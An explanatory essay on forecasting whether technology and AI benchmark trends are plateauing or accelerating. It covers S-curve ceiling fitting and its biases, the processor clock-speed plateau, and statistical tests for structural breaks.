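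The right horizontal axis depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a method is reaching its limit should plot results against compute. Someone who wants to know what models will be able to do in 2028 should plot results against date, or else forecast compute separately, which adds its own errors. Compute doesn't include improvements in algorithms and data, so models that benefit from them beat the old trend. Pretraining compute also excludes reinforcement learning and the computation a reasoning model uses to answer, so developers can shift effort to work that this axis doesn't measure. Plotting against date captures the combined effect of all these changes but can't separate them.

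Evidence is limited on whether release date or compute better forecasts AI benchmark scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) backtested several methods on 38 models. Release date worked better when the forecast went through an intermediate measure of general ability, while compute worked better when the forecast went directly to the benchmark score. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, which is too short for release date and compute to diverge much.

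### Hindcasts of AI benchmarks

The same study also made forecasts for January 2026, which can now be checked. It used each model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. Cybench consists of professional cybersecurity competition tasks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's result gets 1.

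| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

RE-Bench is not a fair test of the trend, because the trend forecast was for agents whose developers hadn't optimised their tools and prompts, and the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, both forecasts were too high. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held the scores down, citing error rates of 5 to 10%, but the OpenAI audit implies a ceiling of about 84%, which is below both forecasts. The clearest forecasting error was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that respondents overrated the companies' reluctance to report high cybersecurity scores, but the trend forecast, which didn't account for such reluctance, was also 16 points too low.

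It's hard to say whether 16 points is a lot, because we can't estimate how much such scores normally vary around their trend from three benchmarks at a single date.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) hindcasts benchmark scores more systematically, always one period ahead. Predicting that the next score would equal the latest one gave smaller errors than predicting the average of all past scores, by about a third with yearly data and a fifth with monthly data. On the monthly data, all five methods that modelled the series over time, including straight-line extrapolation, had even smaller errors. These results support starting a forecast from the latest value, as a random walk does. They provide little evidence of how errors grow over several years, which a forecaster needs to know to judge a plateau.

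*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines benchmarks into a single scale and reports that a trend fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress on that scale. This is one test from a single starting date, whereas Farmer and Lafond had thousands of tests.

### What does not carry over

Farmer and Lafond's formula needs at least four past changes, and with exactly four, the factor that accounts for uncertainty about the size of the noise is 3. Many AI benchmarks don't last four years, so yearly data would give too few changes. Monthly data would give more, but the best score stays flat between releases, then jumps, and never falls, so its changes are very different from the symmetrical noise the formula assumes.

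Costs can keep falling by a constant percentage for decades, but benchmark scores are bounded. Converting the scores to log-odds helps only if the forecaster knows the effective ceiling.

Capability indices and time horizons have no upper bound, but researchers estimate them from a limited set of tasks. Measurement errors don't accumulate the way shocks do. If one model's index is too low by chance, the next reading will tend to bounce back, so successive changes are negatively correlated. The random-walk formula would treat this temporary noise as permanent and make the range for distant years too wide. The threshold for AI could therefore be closer to the trend than the threshold for solar panels, but nobody can tell how much closer without separating measurement errors from lasting shocks.

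Changes in the test cause a different problem. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's results for seven AI systems on two versions of its time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large in the new version. If a forecaster joined the old results to the new ones without correcting for this, progress would appear to speed up by about 20% at the join. The correction is uncertain because, with only seven systems, the 95% interval for the 1.2 factor runs from 1.02 to 1.39.

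Pooling many benchmarks won't make up for short data series as well as pooling technologies did. A bad year for milk has little to do with a bad year for transistors, but most AI benchmarks test the same few models. One disappointing generation therefore lowers all the scores, and thirty benchmarks that fall short in the same year may be little more evidence than one.

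## Can a ceiling be seen before it is reached, and do technologies stay under it?

Farmer and Lafond's random walk has no ceiling, so a forecaster who expects a technology to level off needs a different model. Forecasters usually fit an S-curve and estimate its upper limit from the data so far. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and found that such growth curves remained popular, though the field has no generally accepted best method.

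### Two S-curves

The standard S-curve is the logistic:

$$y(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the date of the inflection, where growth in absolute terms is fastest. The curve is symmetric, so the inflection comes at exactly half the ceiling. The Gompertz curve is an asymmetric alternative:

$$y(t)=L\,e^{-e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

A Gompertz curve inflects at 1/e of its ceiling, or about 37%, and approaches the ceiling more gradually than a logistic curve does. If growth has just begun to slow at a level of 50, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 100 and a Gompertz curve implies 136.

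The two also differ in how the percentage growth rate, g, declines:

$$\text{logistic: } g=k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right),\qquad \text{Gompertz: } g=k\,\ln\frac{L}{y}$$

The proportional growth rate, g, hardly changes on a logistic curve while y is far below its ceiling, whereas on a Gompertz curve it shrinks by the same proportion every year from the start.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

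Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. When an exponential with the same starting value and rate constant k reaches 10, the logistic is at 9.2. With a ceiling of 1,000, it would be at 9.9. A gap of 8% might be measurable if the forecaster knew k, but the forecaster has to estimate k from the same data. An exponential with a k about 4% lower also reaches 9.2 at that time, and until then it never differs from the logistic by much more than 2%.

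Solving the logistic growth formula for the ceiling shows where the trouble lies:

$$L=\frac{y}{1-g/k}$$

Early on, g is almost equal to k, so their difference in the denominator is small, and a slight error in either one changes it a great deal. In the next table, the true ceiling is 100, k is 1, and the forecaster's estimate of the current growth rate is 0.05 too high or too low.

| Current level | True growth rate | Ceiling if the estimate is 0.05 too low | Ceiling if it is 0.05 too high |
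|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 50 | none |
| 10 | 0.90 | 67 | 200 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 83 | 125 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 91 | 111 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 94 | 107 |

The same error that makes the ceiling vanish at a level of 5 moves it by about 10% at the midpoint.

A Gompertz curve's growth rate falls from the start, so in principle its early data contain more information about the ceiling. But the ceiling is y·e^(g/k), where y is the current level, g is the current growth rate, and k is the rate at which g decays, and this estimate is very sensitive to k. With y = 10 and g = 0.46, the ceiling is 215 if k is 0.15, 100 if k is 0.20, and 63 if k is 0.25.

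All this assumes that the forecaster has picked the right formula. *Sigmoids behaving badly* describes a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half the ceiling and then slow down. Two of these curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 can be identical until they reach 50, so even unlimited, perfectly accurate measurements below that level couldn't distinguish them. Three perfect measurements would determine the ceiling of a logistic curve, but only because the forecaster has assumed that the curve is logistic.

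The same paper gives a less artificial example, using two simulated epidemics. Each population has a small group (10% of people) and a large one, which differ in immunity and incubation period. The two case curves coincide for 18 days and then diverge strongly. The first buyers of a product may similarly differ from the majority, in which case their behaviour reveals little about how many people will eventually buy it.

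Knowledge from outside the curve ought to help in estimating its ceiling. In one experiment, researchers took five noisy points from the first 27% of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, which moved to 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. It's hard to tell how much of this accuracy came from the data, because they had assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, and the midpoint of that range is the true ceiling.

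### Fitted ceilings tend to be too low

After 22 years of fitting logistic curves, Modis reports in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, and that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure's constraints allow. Noisier data make the bias worse.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured this bias on 10,000 artificial logistic series of 50 points each. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, a fitting method suited to the noise gave a median estimate of 40% of that ceiling. Non-linear least squares, which was not suited to the noise, gave a median of 70%, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 20% of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The downward bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve.

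The estimated growth rates were about right throughout, so a fit with a badly wrong ceiling can still match the data well. At 5% of the ceiling, the better-suited method typically placed the inflection 7 years away when it was 10 years away. The resulting forecasts followed the true path until about 20% of the ceiling and then fell below it.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* reports a related bias, in which early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level and the inflection always seems close to the present. Wagenvoort's median at 5% was much higher, at eight times the current level. The bias evidently depends on the noise and the method, so a forecaster can't remove it by multiplying every fitted ceiling by the same factor.

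Early forecasts of COVID-19 set the ceiling too low. *Sigmoids behaving badly* cites a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted the pandemic would peak in late October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By the next year, the count was at least ten times as high. Later waves account for part of the error. Each was in effect a new S-curve, and the data from the first wave contained no sign of it.

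Debecker and Modis simulated some 35,000 fits for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the fitted ceiling will be less than 20% with 90% confidence. Modis later quoted 95% for what seems to be the same result. For a technology at 50 with a fitted ceiling of 100, the true ceiling would then lie between 80 and 120, leaving between 30 and 70 of growth still to come. That range is wide even under good conditions, and it accounts only for noise in the data, because the simulated curves were logistic. Marinakis and Walsh are stricter and trust no fitted ceiling before the midpoint.

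The midpoint rule is hard to apply because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell where half of it is. Estimating the midpoint from the fitted curve doesn't help either, since a biased fit will often place the inflection near the latest data point, making it look as if the midpoint has just been reached.

Both Modis and Wagenvoort propose corrections. Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, which he attributes to bad luck because the error was within the range he would expect. Wagenvoort simulates many artificial series with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall short, and raises the original estimate to match. In simulations that stopped at 5% of the ceiling, this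 correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 60% and 125% of it.

That is a large improvement, but the forecaster must know what kind of noise the data contain. The noise in these simulations was also mild, at 0.1 on Wagenvoort's scale. Solar capacity data have an estimated noise of 0.52, and Wagenvoort acknowledges that the correction works less well at such levels.

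S-curve forecasts can also be far too high. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) forecast the number of papers uploaded each month in 148 research fields, three years ahead. It compared S-curves with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. The median percentage errors were similar, 36% for S-curves and 38% for ARIMA, but the mean errors were 985% and 50% because a few S-curve forecasts were many times too high. In fields that had not yet grown much, the fitting procedure put a phase of explosive growth just after the last data point, where there was no data to rule it out.

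These failures came from the early part of the record. On a smaller set of held-out fields, S-curve forecasts had a mean error of 5,876% when they used the first third of the data and 35% when they used the first two-thirds. ARIMA's mean error in the second case was 50%. Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA in general, but their results suggest that S-curves become competitive once much of the growth is visible. Paper counts measure activity in a field, though, so it's unclear how far the result applies to performance.

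### Borrowing the shape from finished technologies

A recent result challenges the rule that forecasters must wait for the midpoint. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected the adoption histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had very similar shapes. A forecast for a new technology can then take its shape from the old ones. The curve they use obeys

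$$g=k\left[1-\left(\frac{y}{L}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

This curve is logistic when β = 1, and its shape approaches the Gompertz as β approaches zero. The best value for the 120 technologies was about 2/3, which puts the inflection point at 46% of the ceiling. In backtests, the central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when they started from 5% adoption and extended decades ahead.

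Accuracy to within a factor of two is impressive for a technology at 5% of its potential, but it still leaves the timing of a plateau in doubt. The same method's 90% range for electricity from solar panels in 2050 is about 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold spread.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look better than it is. Wagenvoort's account of the data describes a cleaning step that keeps only series covering a complete S-curve. This excludes any technology that stalled at 5% and disappeared, yet a forecaster looking at 5% adoption can't know that the technology will survive. Adoption also differs from performance in that it usually has a natural maximum, such as every household owning a telephone, and knowing that maximum helps to constrain the curve. A benchmark score is similar to adoption in this respect if the forecaster knows its effective ceiling.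 Processing speed, cost and the length of task a model can complete have no such obvious limit, so the forecaster has to get the ceiling from the fit or from physics.

The choice of quantity on the vertical axis also matters. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) lists confusion between total stock, yearly additions and market share among the common errors in reading S-curves. Modis gives the example of Microsoft. He would fit a curve to its cumulative revenue if the company is a passing phenomenon, and to its quarterly revenue if it will last. The two forecasts are very different, and the data can't show which is appropriate.

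### After a technology flattens

Even a correct ceiling applies only to one technology. This is the main argument of *Innovation* (1986), by the management consultant Richard Foster. He plotted performance against firms' research effort and argued that each technology follows an S-curve that flattens near a physical limit. Then a different technology, often one that performs worse at first, starts its own curve and ends up higher. The cords that strengthen car tyres went from cotton to rayon, nylon and polyester in this way. A manufacturer who forecast rayon's ceiling correctly could still have underestimated how well later tyre cords would perform.

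*Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, describes how a large S-curve can consist of a cascade of smaller ones. Modis reckons that succession is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches 90%. If two logistic curves of equal height and speed are spaced this way, the growth rate of their total falls to about 42% of its peak midway between the two inflections, then recovers completely. At that low point, the total is half its eventual level. There would be little warning of the recovery, because when the first curve reaches 80% of its ceiling, the second is at a little over 1% of its own.

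Modis accepts that this limits his forecasts. They hold under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. A rival's strong new product is natural if rivals launched such products during that period. An event without precedent in the data voids the forecast. The condition is sensible, but it amounts to assuming that no regime change will occur, when the forecaster often wants to find out whether one will.

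Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drives, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, complicates Foster's account. A drive's capacity depends partly on components such as the head, which reads and writes the data, and the coating on the disk. Individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels for different firms. Some manufacturers decided that the conventional components were close to their limit and moved to newer ones. Others kept improving the conventional components, far beyond the levels at which competitors had given up. The firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage.

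Christensen suggests that an old technology may stop improving because engineers expect it to plateau and move to something else. On a graph of performance against date, the resulting plateau looks the same as one caused by a physical limit. Foster's graph of performance against effort could distinguish the two, since the points would stop moving to the right when the engineers left.

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether a technology's performance follows a single S-curve. They traced the performance of 14 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors and printers. For most of them, performance rose in irregular steps separated by long periods of no improvement, and a series of S-curves fit the data better than a single one. A manager who mistook the first long pause for the final ceiling would often have abandoned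 a technology that could still improve a lot.

A record of the best product on sale, like a best benchmark score, changes only with a new release, so some steps are unavoidable. The length of the pauses between steps is more informative, because many lasted much longer than an ordinary product cycle.

Sood, Tellis and two colleagues later turned the pattern into a forecasting model called Step and Wait (2012). In the model, performance stays flat for a time and then jumps. The model estimates the length of the waits and the size of the jumps partly from the history of other technologies. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 yearly observations. It predicted better than the traditional alternatives, including Moore's law, the Gompertz curve and the Bass model, a popular S-curve for the spread of new products. Moore's law did not hold for all the technologies even within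 a single market.

In a simplified version, a technology has a 20% chance of a step in any year, regardless of what happened before. The chance of no step in the next five years is then about 33%, and in the next ten, about 11%. Even after five flat years, the expected wait for the next step is still five years. A forecaster who believed this model would therefore need a very long pause before concluding that the technology had stopped improving, much as with the random walk for solar panels.

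### The processor that stopped getting faster

Some plateaus do last, and computer processors are a well-known example. A processor works in time with a clock, and for decades each generation had a faster clock and more transistors. The table shows Intel's desktop processors through the change. Rated power is the heat the cooling system must be able to remove.

| Processor | Year | Clock speed (GHz) | Transistors (millions) | Rated power (watts) |
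|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium | 1993 | 0.066 | 3.1 | 16 |
| Pentium 4, first version | 2000 | 1.5 | 42 | 55 |
| Pentium 4 570J | 2004 | 3.8 | 125 | 115 |
| Core i7-965 | 2008 | 3.2 | 731 | 130 |
| Core i7-4770K | 2013 | 3.5 | 1,400 | 84 |

From 1993 to 2004, clock speed rose 58-fold and transistor count rose 40-fold, so both doubled about every two years. From 2004 to 2013, transistor count rose another 11-fold, but the standard clock speed fell slightly. If clock speed had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached about 105 GHz by 2013.

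Clock speed therefore reached a plateau while transistor count kept growing. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip. Whether computing slowed down then depended on the program, because programs that could divide their work among the cores kept getting faster at a good rate, while those that couldn't gained much less.

The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

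$$P\propto C\,V^2 f$$

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor s. Capacitance and voltage both fall by s, and the frequency can rise by s. The power per transistor then falls by s², and since s² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre doesn't change. Engineers could raise the clock speed with every generation at no cost in heat density.

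By the early 2000s, voltage could no longer fall at this pace, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. With V fixed, raising f by a factor of s leaves the power per transistor unchanged, and heat density rises by a factor of s². For a typical generation s is about 1.4, so heat density doubles. If the frequency stays fixed too, heat density rises by a factor of only 1.4, which designers can offset by trimming the voltage a little and leaving parts of the chip idle. This is why chips could keep gaining transistors after heat had stopped clock speeds from rising with them.

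Processor clock speeds showed hardly any sign of slowing before they plateaued. The clock speed of Intel's fastest Pentium 4 doubled from 1.5 to 3.06 GHz between November 2000 and November 2002, then rose only 24% over the next two years. At the end of 2002, the data contained no bend from which an S-curve fit could have estimated the ceiling.

Engineers, however, knew about the cause. Dennard's 1974 paper had noted that leakage does not shrink with the other quantities. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then an Intel executive, warned that on existing trends the heat density of processors would soon match that of a nuclear reactor. The semiconductor industry's official roadmap of the same year still projected clock speeds above 11 GHz for 2010. That forecast was wrong because the industry assumed that designers would find a way around the problem, as they had many times before.

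The plateau hasn't been perfectly flat either. By 2024 the fastest desktop processors could run at just over 6 GHz in short bursts, so a ceiling fitted to the flat years would have been too low.

### What a cause adds to a bend

In these cases, an explanation of what limits a technology was better evidence than the shape of its curve. The heat argument showed which quantity would stop growing and which would continue, and the curve's shape could not have shown either. The disk-drive firms that gave up early had weaker evidence of a limit, since competitors with similar components were still making progress.

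But forecasts based on limits also have a poor record. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. His premise is hard to dispute, because oil is finite and what remains eventually costs too much to extract. American production did peak in 1970. *Sigmoids behaving badly* shows a long series of later forecasts that world production was about to peak, but it kept rising. Shale drilling took American production above its 1970 peak in 2018. The limit was real, but its level depended on prices and drilling methods, which both changed.

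A causal account is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about what people will keep doing. The heat limit assumed silicon transistors and ordinary cooling, and it held because nobody found an affordable replacement for either. Hubbert's limit assumed a particular view of which oil was recoverable, and it failed in the United States when that view became outdated. A shortage of text may likewise limit pretraining, but new data or a method that needs less data would ease that limit.

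A forecaster who knows what will cause a ceiling can also measure that cause as well as the trend. The rated power of Intel's processors more than tripled between 1993 and 2000, when growth in clock speed showed no sign of slowing, and it doubled again by 2004. Anyone who plotted power alongside clock speed could have seen the limit approaching years before clock speed stopped rising.

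## Which tests detect a change of slope, and how soon?

When nobody has identified or measured what limits a technology, a forecaster must judge from the curve alone whether its slope has changed by more than chance would explain. The standard tests, which come from economics, compare the fit of one line through all the data with the fit of separate lines before and after a possible break.

### A date fixed in advance

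The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, is for a date chosen before anyone looks at the data. The forecaster fits one line to all n points and adds up the squared errors (SSE₁), then fits one line to the points before the date and another to those after it, and adds up the squared errors again (SSE₂). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the noise that remains:

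$$F=\frac{(SSE_1-SSE_2)/k}{SSE_2/(n-2k)}$$

Here k is the number of coefficients that may change. It is 2 for a straight line, which has a level and a slope.

Suppose there are 12 points, and the total squared error is 24 with one line and 10 with two. Then F is (14/2)/(10/8), or 5.6. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent and normally distributed, F exceeds 5.6 about 3% of the time, so the result passes the usual 5% level, which requires an F above 4.5.

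Because the second line can start at any height, a jump in level also raises F, even if the slope is the same on both sides. A forecaster who cares about the slope also has to compare the two fitted slopes.

### A date found by searching

People usually choose the break date after seeing the graph. Someone who notices a bend around the first reasoning models and then runs a Chow test at that date has already searched the data by eye. The Quandt–Andrews test makes the search explicit by calculating F at every eligible date and keeping the largest value. It skips dates near either end, usually the first and last 15% of the data, because a break there would leave too few points to fit one of the two lines.

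The largest of many F values tends to be high even when nothing has changed, so it needs a higher threshold. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, calculated a table of thresholds from 100,000 simulations. With two coefficients and 15% trimming, the 5% threshold corresponds to an F of 5.86. The table gives about 3.0 for a single date in the middle of the data, so searching across dates nearly doubles the threshold. The F of 5.6 in the example is just below the higher threshold.

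These thresholds hold only for large samples. With 12 points, the correct threshold for a fixed date is 4.5 instead of 3.0, so the threshold for a searched date is probably above 5.9 as well. It can't be higher than 9.8 in this example. If each line needs at least three points, there are seven possible dates, and the chance that F reaches 5.6 on at least one of them is at most seven times 3%, or 21%. For an F of 9.8, that upper bound is 5%.

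The theory also assumes that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample, which a time trend does not. In his lecture *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) warns that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples. His example is a forecasting model of US output with seven coefficients and about 200 quarterly observations. According to the tabulated thresholds, the probability of getting a statistic this large by chance was 0.8%. When Hansen ran the same search on many artificial series with no break, the probability rose to 10.6%. Few AI benchmarks have close to 200 observations, so simulating the search is safer than using the table.

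Dating a break is harder than detecting one. The usual estimate is the date that minimizes the squared error. For Hansen's output model, that was the last quarter of 1980. One method for calculating a 90% interval gave 1979 to 1982. Another gave 1981 to 2011, which excludes the estimate. Hansen is unsure whether the second method's intervals are too wide.

The search also has little power to find a break near the end of the data, where a forecaster most needs to find one. Andrews proposed a test for this case that compares the errors in the last few points with those in every earlier run of the same length. With 12 points and a suspected break before the last three, there are only seven earlier runs. Even if the last three points have larger errors than all seven runs, that would happen by chance about one time in eight when there is no break.

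### Several breaks and other curves

A long series may have more than one break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual method, which finds the set of breaks that gives the smallest total squared error. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 100 points and three breaks, there are more than 150,000 combinations, but only 5,050 stretches of consecutive points. The algorithm in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* fits each stretch once and stores the result, so the number of fits grows only with the square of the number of points, however many breaks there are. It then builds the best division of a long series from the best divisions of shorter ones.

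More breaks always reduce the squared error, so the forecaster also needs a rule for when to stop. One common rule is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$BIC=n\ln\frac{SSE}{n}+p\ln n$$

where p is the number of fitted coefficients. The curve with the lowest BIC wins. The first term rewards a close fit, and the second charges for every extra coefficient. BIC can also compare curves that are not special cases of each other, such as a broken line and an exponential, which the F-test can't do.

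In the 12-point example, BIC is 13.3 for one line and 10.2 for two, counting the break date as a fifth coefficient. The lower BIC favors a break, but the Quandt–Andrews test doesn't detect one. The results differ because, with 12 points, each rule amounts to a different threshold for F.

| Rule | F needed for a break | Verdict on 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower BIC, counting the date as a coefficient | 3.4 | Break |
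| Date fixed in advance, 5% level | 4.5 | Break |
| Date searched for, large-sample table | 5.9 | No break |
| Date searched for, upper bound for seven dates | 9.8 | No break |

With so few points, BIC penalizes the extra parameters of a break only lightly. It's reasonable to use it for choosing among candidate curves, but a lower BIC shouldn't be reported as a statistically significant break.

### Scoring curves on later data

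Unlike these rules, which all judge a curve by the data used to fit it, expanding-window validation tests the curve on later data, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the method to eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The first window contains enough early data to give each curve at least four or five points. Epoch AI fits every curve to that window, measures its errors on later data, adds one observation to the window and repeats. The main score is the average error over the six months after each window, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

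Epoch AI then checks whether the best-performing curve keeps its lead after dropping one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the data for daily series. If another curve beats it in at least 5% of these trials, that curve also counts as one of the best-performing. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

Validation protects against curves that fit past data closely but forecast badly. It can't show that a broken line predicts a break in advance, because windows that end before the break contain no sign of the new slope. The broken line can forecast better only in later windows, which may be few and share most of their data. Validation also doesn't fully remove hindsight, because the researcher chooses which curves to include after seeing the whole series.

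### Three sources of false breaks

Smooth curvature is the first source. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that if a trend steepens continuously, a break test will reject the single line once there are enough data, and will return a date even though nothing happened then. A quadratic curve shows how strong this effect can be. Without noise, the squared error of a straight line over a stretch of length T is proportional to T⁵. Splitting the stretch at a fraction s leaves

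$$s^5+(1-s)^5$$

of the original error. This is smallest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1/16. Two lines therefore remove 94% of the error, and the estimated break always falls in the middle of the data. If the forecaster adds two years of data, the estimated date moves by one year. With a real break, the date should stay roughly where it was, so re-estimating it as data arrive is a useful check.

Vera-Valdés recommends testing for curvature by adding a curved term to the straight line and checking whether that term's coefficient is above zero. The paper uses two such terms, t² and the more slowly growing t log t. With the linear trend removed, their correlation over 1970–2025 was 0.97, so even 56 years of monthly data hardly distinguish the two shapes. A positive result therefore shows that the rate of warming is not constant, but not which curve the warming follows.

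Random-walk noise can also produce false breaks, because the usual tests assume that shocks soon fade. Suppose 12 points follow a random walk with constant drift, and a forecaster fits one line to the first six and another to the last six. The two slopes will typically differ by 0.65 times one period's noise. The regression's standard error for that difference is only about 0.25 in the same units, so the difference is typically 2.6 standard errors from zero even though the drift never changed. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends among three major innovations in the field, but a dozen points is little data for such a test.

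The third source is plotting only record-setting models, a common way to show AI progress. The best of many models is likely to score higher than the best of a few. If scores at a given date vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the best of two models averages 0.56σ above the mean and the best of ten averages 1.54σ above it. An industry that goes from two releases a quarter to ten will therefore raise its records by about one σ without building better models on average. Spread over a year or two, this rise looks like a steeper slope.

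Periods with frequent releases also contribute more points, so an ordinary regression gives them more weight. To check for this, Epoch AI fits the curves to several versions of each series. One includes all the main numbered releases from three large developers, whether or not they set a record. Another uses daily values from lines drawn between consecutive records, so that a month with many releases counts no more than a month with few.

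### Placebo dates

A simple check for false breaks is to repeat the test at dates when nothing important happened. If these placebo dates produce equally strong breaks, the result at the date of interest is weak evidence of a real change, whatever its nominal significance.

Rafe and Das (2026) used this check in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, a study of how AI patents relate to public interest, as measured by Google searches. They tested the months of four milestones in 2022, the releases of DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion, ChatGPT and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and used the other eight months as placebos. For each month, they measured how much better separate fits to the year before and the year after described the data than a single fit to both years. The strongest break was in February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th of 12.

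This is good evidence against singling out the ChatGPT month, but it doesn't rule out a change during 2022. The year after February includes most of 2022's milestones, so the February placebo may have picked up their effects. Neighbouring months also share nearly all their data. Even if the ChatGPT month had ranked first, that would have been weak evidence, since any given month has a one-in-twelve chance of ranking first by luck. Placebo dates work better when their windows exclude the event, but a short AI series may have no such dates.

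### How soon a simulated acceleration shows up

To find out how quickly a real change would become visible, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* added accelerations to simulated data. The simulated models' capability rises linearly, with random noise, until a chosen date, and then rises two, four or eight times as fast. Benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the original rate. The example setup has 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores below 5% or above 95%.

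They then hide the true capabilities and estimate them from the scores, using the same joint scale as for real models. Finally, they fit a line with one break to the frontier models, estimating the date of the break from the data, and count an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the new slope to the old one exceeds a threshold.

With moderate noise and every model accelerating, this method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only some did (the paper gives the smaller share as 25% in one place and 10% in another). The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, with a fourfold acceleration taking only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

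However, the same method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the observation window. Suppose a real doubling has a 10% chance of occurring in some period, and the method always detects it. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, only 23% of the method's alarms would be real. The researchers call the method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm.

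The detection time of two to three months is therefore optimistic. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real changes. The simulated noise is also independent from one model to the next, so it doesn't include the lasting shocks of a random walk.

Lasting shocks can make detection far slower. If a forecaster compares the average yearly change before and after a break, with m years on each side, the difference reaches two standard errors when

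$$m=\frac{8K^2}{\delta^2}$$

where K is one year's noise and δ is the change in drift. For solar panels, with K at 0.15, it would take 72 years on each side to notice if the drift halved from 0.10 to 0.05. For transistors, it would take about seven.

Repeating a test with every new model raises the chance of a false alarm, so the test needs to be corrected for repetition. Vera-Valdés made this correction when repeating the temperature test in 432 windows, each a month longer than the last. With the t log t term, acceleration became detectable in mid-2023 in one dataset, late 2023 in a second and mid-2024 in a third. In two others it was still undetectable at the end of 2025, although a single test on the full data found it in all five. The date of detection therefore depends on the measurements and on how often the test is run, and it can be much later than the change itself.

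### Why a slowdown is harder to see

The simulations included only accelerations. A slowdown would probably take longer to detect, partly because halving a slope changes it by half as much as doubling it. By the formula above, a halving takes four times as long to detect as a doubling, which for solar panels means 72 years instead of 18.

Plotting only records makes the difference larger. Suppose a developer releases one model each quarter, each scores 2 points higher than the last, and a graph shows the 12 records so far. If the rate of progress then doubles, the next four models all appear on the graph above the old line. If progress stops, the next four models set no records and the graph doesn't change. A regression on the 12 records gives the same slope as it did a year earlier, with the same apparent precision, and a break test has no new data.

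A partial slowdown has a similar problem. When true gains are small compared with the noise in the scores, many models that are slightly better than the last will score below the record and be left off the graph. Points therefore appear less often, and each one overstates the gain since the last because the models that remain were partly lucky.

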